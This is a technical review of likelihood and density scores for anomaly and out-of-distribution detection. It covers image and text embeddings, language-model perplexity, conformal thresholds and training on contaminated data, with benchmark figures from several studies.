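An embedding is a list of features that a pretrained network computes from an input. ADBench includes ten sets of embeddings, five from image collections and five from text. In each set, normal inputs and anomalies come from the same collection, so the SVHN task here differs from the one in which SVHN images are the anomalies for a CIFAR-10 model. Kim, Phee and Yoon compared their flow with six neural detectors, and it did best on nine of the ten sets.

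On image embeddings, it scored 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.946 for FashionMNIST, but only 0.584 for SVHN, where it was still the best of the seven. On text, it scored 0.759 for AG News, 0.655 for a collection of newsgroup posts and 0.501 for IMDB film reviews, where the best rival reached only 0.540. Every detector was close to guessing on IMDB, so the embeddings may not contain the information needed to find the anomalies.

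A likely reason for the successes is that the network discards much of the fine detail that dominates likelihood in pixels and keeps features that distinguish kinds of object. Weak correlation explains them less well. The CIFAR-10 embeddings have 512 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, and this ratio of 4.5% is higher than for raw pixels but far below the ratios of the four tables.

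Two studies from 2025 tested the likelihood of learned features with stronger density models. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues used a pretrained network, the encoder, to turn each ImageNet photograph into a vector of about 400 to 2,600 features. They then trained a small diffusion model on these vectors and scored new images by the probability-flow likelihood of their features. Training the diffusion model took only about 12 minutes on one graphics card because the vectors were so short.

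The tests used four unfamiliar datasets: textures, plant photographs from iNaturalist, and two collections of other objects. The table gives average AUROC for five of the encoders tested. The "Residual" score measures how much of a feature vector falls outside the main directions in which normal features vary.

| Encoder | Data used to train the encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
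|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-50d | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

With the ViT encoder, likelihood matched the classifier energy score's average of 0.949 and had almost the same FPR95 (22.8% compared with 22.4%). A version that also used the class predicted for each image reached 0.964, the best result in the comparison. But nearest neighbours beat the plain diffusion likelihood on all five of the other encoders trained with labels, with the largest gap on convolutional networks. Ding and colleagues, who ran the tests, suggest that density is harder to estimate for those networks because they have more features.

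Järve and colleagues tested the same idea with a ResNet-18 classifier, a small convolutional network. For each of three normal datasets, they downloaded a classifier, trained a diffusion model on its features, and compared the diffusion likelihood with simpler scores computed from the same features. The table gives AUROC. The single Gaussian treats the features as independent.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar images | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
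|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clearly different | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clearly different | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | Clearly different | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

Modelling features instead of pixels removed the best-known inversion. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the diffusion likelihood of the features had an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN, whereas diffusion models of the pixels had scored below 0.1. On ImageNet-200, the feature likelihood was barely better than guessing on images similar to the normal data, and it did worse than the single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or needed more training.

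A different score from the same kind of diffusion model did much better on ImageNet-200, reaching 0.809 for similar images and 0.857 for clearly different ones. For each of the classifier's five most likely classes, it measures how well the diffusion model removes noise from the features when given that class, then checks whether one class fits much better than the others. The score is closer to a measure of confidence in the label than to a density, and it needs class labels.

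It is unclear whether a better density model of features always detects unfamiliar images better. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models of varying quality on DINOv2 features and found that those with fewer bits per dimension on normal images were also better at detection. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with Gaussian mixtures, which detected better as their fit to a ResNet-50's features got worse. The studies used different encoders and families of densities, so neither result is a general rule.

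### How much of the work does the encoder do?

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of score in Ding and colleagues' tests. The AUROC of diffusion likelihood ranged from 0.638 to 0.952 across the five encoders listed above. For any one encoder, the AUROCs of the three scores differed by at most 0.065.

Much of the success therefore depends on the encoders' pretraining data, even though the density model itself needs no labels. The ViT encoder was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, which has far more categories than the 1,000 that counted as normal. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Both collections probably contain many images that resemble the supposed anomalies.

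DINO and MAE provide a fairer test of detection from unlabelled normal data, because they were trained without labels on ImageNet-1K, the normal dataset. Likelihood computed on their features reached an average AUROC of 0.872 for DINO and 0.638 for MAE. With MAE, it tended to rate photographs of plants as more normal than the ImageNet images, giving an AUROC of 0.414. Nearest neighbours scored 0.480 and the residual 0.425 on the same photographs, so switching to either of these would not have solved the problem.

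A medical test shows the same dependence. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of tissue without tumours as normal and images with tumours as anomalies. Likelihood scored 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, and 0.894 with features from UNI, an encoder trained on tissue images. Nearest neighbours scored almost the same, at 0.608 and 0.884. UNI was trained without tumour labels, but its training images probably included tumours.

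An encoder can also discard information that a detector needs. Li and colleagues estimated how often this happens by training a linear classifier on the features of images labelled as normal or unfamiliar. Even with these labels, which ordinary detectors don't have, the classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on difficult datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on those features, which is somewhat too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

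Even when the features contain the right information, normal data alone may not reveal which features matter. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated the unfamiliar images from ImageNet, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But combinations chosen to detect one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others. A density over all the features has to weight them before anyone knows which anomalies will appear.

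### Sequence likelihood as a score for text

Most language models are autoregressive, so they give the likelihood of a text directly. The text's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

That sum depends heavily on length, because every extra token lowers it. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a log-likelihood of −16.1, while 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have −69.3. The longer text looks far more abnormal even though each of its tokens was easier to predict. Researchers therefore usually average over the T tokens and often report the result as perplexity:

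perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

The shorter text has a perplexity of 5 and the longer one has a perplexity of 2, so the shorter text now gets the more abnormal score. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Averaging also makes the score depend on length, but in a different way. Suppose a log entry has ten tokens, nine ordinary ones with a probability of 0.5 each and a suspicious one with a probability of 0.0001. Its perplexity is 4.7. If the same suspicious token appears among 99 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only 2.2, close to the 2.0 of a text with only ordinary tokens. In a short text, by contrast, one rare but harmless word can dominate the average. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for recognizing machine-written text, lists very short texts and errors in dividing text into tokens among the causes of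 troublesome perplexity values, and suggests filtering out extreme values first.

Common phrasing also distorts the score, much as smooth backgrounds do in images. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used five small language models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families to score human-written and machine-written answers. The models gave machine-written text lower perplexity, which is a likelihood inversion if human writing is the normal data. The benchmark therefore treated low perplexity, rather than high, as the sign of a machine. Here the researchers could choose the direction because they knew in advance what the anomalies would look like.

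Reversing the score leads to mistakes on predictable human writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that absolute perplexity wrongly flagged formal human prose as machine-written. The remedy was a likelihood ratio, similar to the one described earlier that used a background model for images and DNA. A second language model, tuned on human writing, estimated how predictable a text would be if a person had written it. Adding this estimate raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 when the human texts were New York Times articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 on another set. These figures use the best weight for the second model, and the correction made the detector worse at recognizing text from different generators.

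### Perplexity in security logs

Computer logs seem well suited to this approach because routine entries are repetitive. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) proposes scoring each log entry by its perplexity given earlier entries:

log q(x | c) = Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

Here c is the context taken from past logs, which matters because an entry can be normal after one event and suspicious after another. For example, an administrator's password reset might be routine after a support request but strange in the middle of the night. The method flags an entry if its perplexity exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that attacks differ from normal logs in their vocabulary, syntax or order of events. That assumption would fail for an intruder who uses ordinary commands in an ordinary order.

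*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines a detector of employees who misuse their access. The researchers wrote each simulated employee's day as text and fine-tuned a language model on the days of harmless employees. Each day's score is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

The average includes tokens that describe logins and other activity, but also tokens that describe the calendar, the employee's position and simulated personality traits. An employee with an unusual profile can therefore get a higher score than a colleague who did exactly the same things. A high score means that the model predicted the text badly, which is weaker evidence of malicious intent than a security team may assume.

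### Density scores on a language model's activations

A language model's internal activations provide features for text, as an encoder's outputs do for images. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared activation-based scores with perplexity. They used PEGASUS, a model trained to summarize BBC news articles, and tried to detect texts from four other sources. PEGASUS estimates the probability of a summary given an article, so the perplexity is that of the summary it writes.

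The simplest alternative averages each text's activations over all its tokens and fits a single Gaussian to the averages from normal texts. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's centre, which ranks texts in the same order as the Gaussian's negative log-density. The table gives AUROC. Samsum is a collection of chat conversations.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Samsum | Average |
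|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.638 |
| Gaussian on activations for the summary | 0.627 | 0.874 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.860 |
| Gaussian on activations for the article | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.884 |
| AP-OOD on activations for the article | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

Perplexity ranked articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as less abnormal than familiar ones. One possible reason is a failure that Hofmann and colleagues cite from earlier work, in which a model trained on BBC articles produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles. Such a stock sentence can be easy to predict even though it is useless as a summary. The perplexity of an output measures the model's confidence in what it wrote, and that confidence can be high even when the input is unfamiliar.

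The Gaussian did much better, but averaging over tokens can hide anomalies. In an example by Hofmann and colleagues, every text has two tokens with two features each. A normal text's tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while an anomaly's lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages can separate them, although the individual tokens are easy to distinguish.

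AP-OOD learns several weighted averages over a text's tokens and measures how far each lies from its value across all the training texts. With equal weights and enough averages, it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. In general it is a learned distance rather than the density of a text. On summarization, it reduced the average FPR95 to 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Gaussian on article activations. On English-to-French translation, which was much harder, it improved the best earlier FPR95 only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so most unfamiliar texts still passed as normal.

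Feature quality matters as much for text as for images. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared detectors on embeddings from older language models, such as GloVe and BERT, and from larger ones, including Llama 3, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models. They also varied how they combined the token features, which gave 33 embeddings of each dataset. Detection depended strongly on embedding quality. On embeddings from large language models, neural detectors had no advantage over nearest neighbours or a one-class support vector machine.

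## How are thresholds set, and what if the unlabelled data contain anomalies?

Most of the comparisons so far used AUROC, which needs no threshold. But a system that blocks payments or stops a machine needs one to turn each score into a decision, and it usually has to be set before anyone has seen an anomaly. The simplest way is to score some normal inputs that the model did not train on and put the threshold at the value that 95% of them fall below. About 5% of future normal inputs should then raise a false alarm. Training inputs are unsuitable because models usually fit them slightly better than new data. Glow did so on CIFAR-10, so a threshold based on its training images would flag too many new photographs.

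### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction turns this rule of thumb into a guarantee. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard version. The user sets aside n normal inputs as a calibration set, scores them (higher means more abnormal), and computes for each new input

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

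The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, it flags an input when at most four calibration scores are at least as high as its own. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it is in the top five at most 5% of the time. Without ties, the false alarm rate is also at least α − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs.

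The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for a likelihood, an energy or any other score, even random numbers, however badly the model fits. The guarantee therefore covers only false alarms, and a detector that satisfies it may still miss every anomaly.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the actual false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across sets. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. With n calibration inputs, p can never be below 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 inputs and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999.

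### What breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires new normal inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it no longer holds if that distribution drifts. Suppose normal readings follow N(0,1) during calibration, and the detector flags anything beyond ±1.96. If the mean gradually rises to 1 as the sensor ages, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 17%. Some versions of the method reweight the calibration inputs to match the new ones, but they require some knowledge of how the distribution has changed.

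Anomalies in the calibration set usually have the opposite effect. If it contains n₀ normal inputs and n₁ anomalies, Bashari and colleagues prove that

false alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of those anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are anomalies that outscore every normal input, and the target is 2%. The threshold then falls among the anomalies themselves. The bound on the false alarm rate drops to 0.1%, but a new anomaly of the same kind gets flagged only 65% of the time. A clean calibration set would have caught all of them.

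Bashari and colleagues warn that false alarms can exceed the target if anomalies score lower than normal inputs, as in a likelihood inversion. Under the formula this excess is small, so an inverted score does harm mainly by missing anomalies. With all 30 anomalies at the bottom of the ranking, F is 1 and the bound rises only from 2% to 2.06%.

Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove anomalies also deletes normal inputs that happen to score high. Bashari and colleagues compared several remedies for contamination, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data and six unfamiliar image datasets. The table gives averages for 5% contamination and a target false alarm rate of 1%, with the same detector in every row.

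| Calibration set | False alarm rate | Detection rate relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, left as it is | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All anomalies removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked by hand, anomalies removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random inputs checked by hand, normal ones kept | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of inputs catches the most anomalies, but produces more than three times the permitted false alarms. Checking the 50 highest-scoring inputs by hand recovers most of the lost detection and keeps false alarms within the target. Checking 50 random inputs instead achieves nothing, because the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%.

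### Base rates

A 5% false alarm rate doesn't mean that 5% of alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the detector catches 90% of fraud with a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real. In general, if anomalies make up a share π of the inputs, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

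Catching every fraudulent payment would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. If just one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, less than 2% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common anomalies are, so some researchers report AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are real over different detection rates. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, so values from test sets with different proportions of anomalies aren't directly comparable.

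### When the training pool contains anomalies

So far the contamination has affected only the threshold, but in unlabelled data it usually affects the model too. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, report that the median share of anomalies across the datasets in ADBench, the benchmark collection from the previous section, is 5%. They also state that density methods rely on the assumption that normal data are concentrated and anomalies are spread out.

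Suppose 95% of a pool follows N(0,1), and the other 5% is a tight cluster of anomalies from N(10, 0.1²), such as repeated readings from one broken sensor. A perfect density model of the pool gives the centre of the cluster a density of

0.05 × 0.399 / 0.1 = 0.20

A normal point at x has a density of 0.95 × 0.399 × exp(−x²/2), which is below 0.20 when x is more than 1.13 from zero. About 26% of normal points are that far out, so the model ranks them as more abnormal than the centre of the cluster. The AUROC is 0.83, but a threshold that accepts 95% of normal points also accepts 89% of the anomalies.

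If the same anomalies are instead spread evenly from −50 to 50, their density is only 0.0005, and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal points accepts about 4% of the anomalies. The model is exact in both cases and the contamination rate is the same. The cluster passes because its inputs are common in the pool, so the model correctly assigns them high density.

Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, trained a network on 57 datasets to estimate the slope of the log-density, and used the steepness of the slope as the abnormality score. Its average AUC-PR was 0.627 with clean training data, the best in the comparison, but only 0.188 with training data that contained anomalies, behind nearest neighbours at 0.239. Livernoche and colleagues explain that denoising pulls the slope towards zero at every training point, so the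 network learns to score anomalies in the training data as normal. Part of the drop may also come from the test data, because the clean setting uses half of the normal rows for training, which leaves a higher share of anomalies for testing and so favours a higher AUC-PR.

Other tests vary the contamination rate. *IMPACT* (2026) found that detectors for time series got steadily worse as contamination rose from 2% to 10%. *SetAD* (2025) tested models on tabular data at rates from 2% to 20%. Every model got worse, and most declined sharply.

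### Trimming and robust fitting

One defence against anomalies in the unlabelled data is to fit a model, discard the least likely inputs and fit again. This works when the anomalies are scattered, but much less well when they are clustered. In the evenly spread example, discarding the 5% of the pool with the lowest density removes 94% of the anomalies. In the cluster example, the same step removes only about 10% of them, and about nine in ten of the discarded points are normal.

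Robust fitting can succeed where trimming fails because it restricts the shape of the normal data. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method finds the most compact subset containing at least half of the pool and fits a single bell curve to it. In the cluster example, the most compact half consists of normal points within about 0.7 of zero. The cluster doesn't affect the fitted curve and gets the highest abnormality scores. However, MCD would also flag a second, smaller group of normal inputs. In the contaminated tests by Livernoche and colleagues, this classical method had an AUC-PR of 0.321 and the highest AUROC, 0.730.

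Livernoche and colleagues improved their network by trimming the data during training. They kept a slowly updated copy of the network, used it to score each batch, and dropped the 20% of inputs with the most abnormal scores before each update. The slow updates to the copy keep a temporary mistake from reinforcing itself. Trimming raised AUC-PR from 0.188 to 0.343, slightly above MCD. The fixed cutoff relies on less than 20% of the pool being anomalous, and when contamination was very low, the performance of nearest neighbours and isolation forests still declined more gradually than the network's.

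*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) does not assume a contamination rate. It trains an autoencoder and measures how closely each reconstruction matches its input during early training. It then removes inputs whose measurements fall in sparse regions. Any detector can be trained on the remaining inputs, but the method still relies on anomalies being sparse in the space of these measurements.

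Patra and Ben Taieb correct the model after training instead. They add outside evidence T(x), which is higher for inputs that look normal, to the contaminated model's log-density:

corrected score = log p(x) + T(x)/β

Higher scores mean more normal inputs, and β controls the weight given to the evidence. For images, T comes from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, which compares each image with written descriptions of normal and defective examples. The table shows AUROC at 10% contamination for FastFlow, a detector built on a normalizing flow. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one category is normal and the rest are anomalous. MVTec and RealIAD contain photographs of industrial products.

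| Dataset | FastFlow | CLIP alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.629 | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| MVTec | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| RealIAD | 0.820 | 0.657 | 0.772 |

The combination beat both of its parts only on MVTec. On CIFAR-10, its performance came almost entirely from the evidence, and on RealIAD, weak evidence made the flow perform worse.

### Latent outlier exposure

Trimming throws away suspected anomalies, although they contain information about what to reject. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use them for training. Their method needs two losses with opposite effects. If the normal loss is an input's squared distance from a learned centre, for example, the anomaly loss can be one divided by that squared distance. Training repeats three steps on each batch:

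1. Compute both losses for every input and subtract the anomaly loss from the normal loss.
2. Label the inputs with the largest differences as anomalies, up to an assumed contamination rate.
3. Update the network to reduce the anomaly loss on those inputs and the normal loss on the others.

Because a suspected anomaly may actually be normal, a "soft" version gives it half of each loss. After training, the detector scores new inputs by the normal loss alone, in case future anomalies are different from those in the training data.

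Qiu and colleagues tested the method with a detector that learns from transformed copies of each input's features. The table gives AUROC when one image category is treated as normal and 10% of the training data are anomalies.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| Contamination ignored | 0.913 | 0.850 |
| Suspected anomalies removed | 0.935 | 0.891 |
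| Latent outlier exposure | 0.949 | 0.929 |

The contamination came from the same categories as the test anomalies, so the training data already included examples of what the network had to detect. Misjudging the contamination rate by 5 percentage points did little harm on CIFAR-10, lowering AUROC by at most 0.014. But the labels can also be wrong. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, the standard version scored 0.596, compared with 0.760 from ignoring the contamination and 0.792 from the soft version.

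### Learning from a mixed pool

A company with a working classifier has the labelled examples used to train it and a stream of unlabelled inputs from everyday use. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) uses both in a method called WOODS. WOODS trains the network to flag as many of the unlabelled inputs as possible, while flagging at most about 5% of the labelled normal images and keeping its classification loss to no more than twice the original network's.

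The method works without labels showing which pool images are anomalies. If 10% of the pool is anomalous and the detector accepts 95% of normal images and half of the anomalies, it accepts 90.5% of the pool. The first constraint keeps the acceptance rate for normal images at 95%, so the network can lower the overall rate only by rejecting more anomalies, reaching 85.5% if it rejects them all. This assumes that the normal images in the pool have the same distribution as the labelled images. If that distribution has drifted, the network can also lower the overall rate by rejecting new kinds of normal image.

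WOODS uses the classifier energy score and accepts an image if its energy is below zero. Counts of accepted images have no useful gradient, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. They also increase the penalty on a constraint whenever the network violates it.

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and 10% anomalies in the pool, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5% on five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 72.1% for the plain energy score. Fine-tuning the energy as if the whole pool were outliers did worse than WOODS, at 19.7%, because it also raises the energy of the pool's normal images. In each of these tests, the pool's anomalies came from the same dataset as the test anomalies. When the pool's anomalies were random web images instead, WOODS averaged 54.3% on the same five datasets.

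Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, separate the anomalies explicitly. Their method, SAL, starts with a classifier trained on the labelled images. For each pool image, it computes how the loss would change the last layer's weights, treating the predicted class as correct, and subtracts the average of this gradient over the labelled images. It then finds the direction v in which the pool's gradients vary most around that average:

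filtering score = (gradient difference · v)²

Unlabelled images with higher filtering scores than about 95% of the labelled images become candidate anomalies. A second classifier then learns to tell these candidates from the labelled images. Du and colleagues prove that both steps have small errors if there is enough data, the known classes are easy to learn and the unlabelled pool differs enough from the normal data.

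The final detector can work well even when many of the candidates are normal. In a pool with 5% texture images, the filter missed 37% of the textures and wrongly selected 3.1% of the normal images. Because normal images were far more common, only about half of the candidates were real anomalies. The final detector still had an FPR95 of 5.8%, almost the same as with a pool that was half textures.

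On the five CIFAR-100 tests, SAL averaged 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the best version of WOODS, which replaces the energy with a small separate classifier. SAL's results depend on what the pool contains. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its average was 0.7% when the anomalies in the pool matched those in the test, and 7.5% when the pool contained random web images. Both methods require a clean, labelled set of normal images, so they can't help a user who has only the contaminated pool.

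### Choosing a model without anomalies

Detectors have many settings, such as the size of a flow or the amount of noise in training. Without labelled anomalies, a user can measure how well each version fits held-out data, but not how well it detects anomalies. A better fit can come with worse detection even when the normal data are clean, as it did with Li and colleagues' mixtures.

Contamination can make held-out likelihood higher for the wrong model. For the pool with the tight cluster, the exact density of the pool has a higher likelihood, on average, than a model of N(0,1) alone when both are evaluated on held-out data from the same pool.

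| Model | Average log-likelihood on the pool | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact density of the pool | −1.50 | 0.83 |
| N(0,1) only | −3.89 | 1.00 |

The model that ignores the cluster of anomalies separates them perfectly from the normal data, but its held-out likelihood is far lower than that of a model that fits the cluster, because the held-out data contain the same anomalies. Calibrating the threshold doesn't help choose between the models either, since every candidate can have the same false alarm rate.

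In general, we can't choose the best detector from normal data alone, because the choice depends on the anomalies, and normal data contain no information about them. A selection rule therefore needs assumptions about how anomalies differ from normal data, as Garov and Chaudhuri found for detection itself.

Published results often rely on information that users lack. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known anomalies to choose settings, and the settings in the flow study on ADBench were chosen by average AUROC on the benchmark itself. Livernoche and colleagues used one configuration for all 57 datasets and set the noise for each column according to how heavy its tails were, which requires no labels. That is closer to what a user could do, although they supported their choice of constants with tests on the same benchmark. Patra and Ben Taieb proposed choosing β by comparing the model's confidence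 with that of the outside evidence. The results were often similar to those with a fixed β of 0.5, or slightly worse.

A few labels can help if the user chooses carefully which inputs to label. If 1% of inputs are anomalous, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring inputs from each candidate detector shows how many of its top alarms are real, but it misses anomalies that every candidate ranks as normal.
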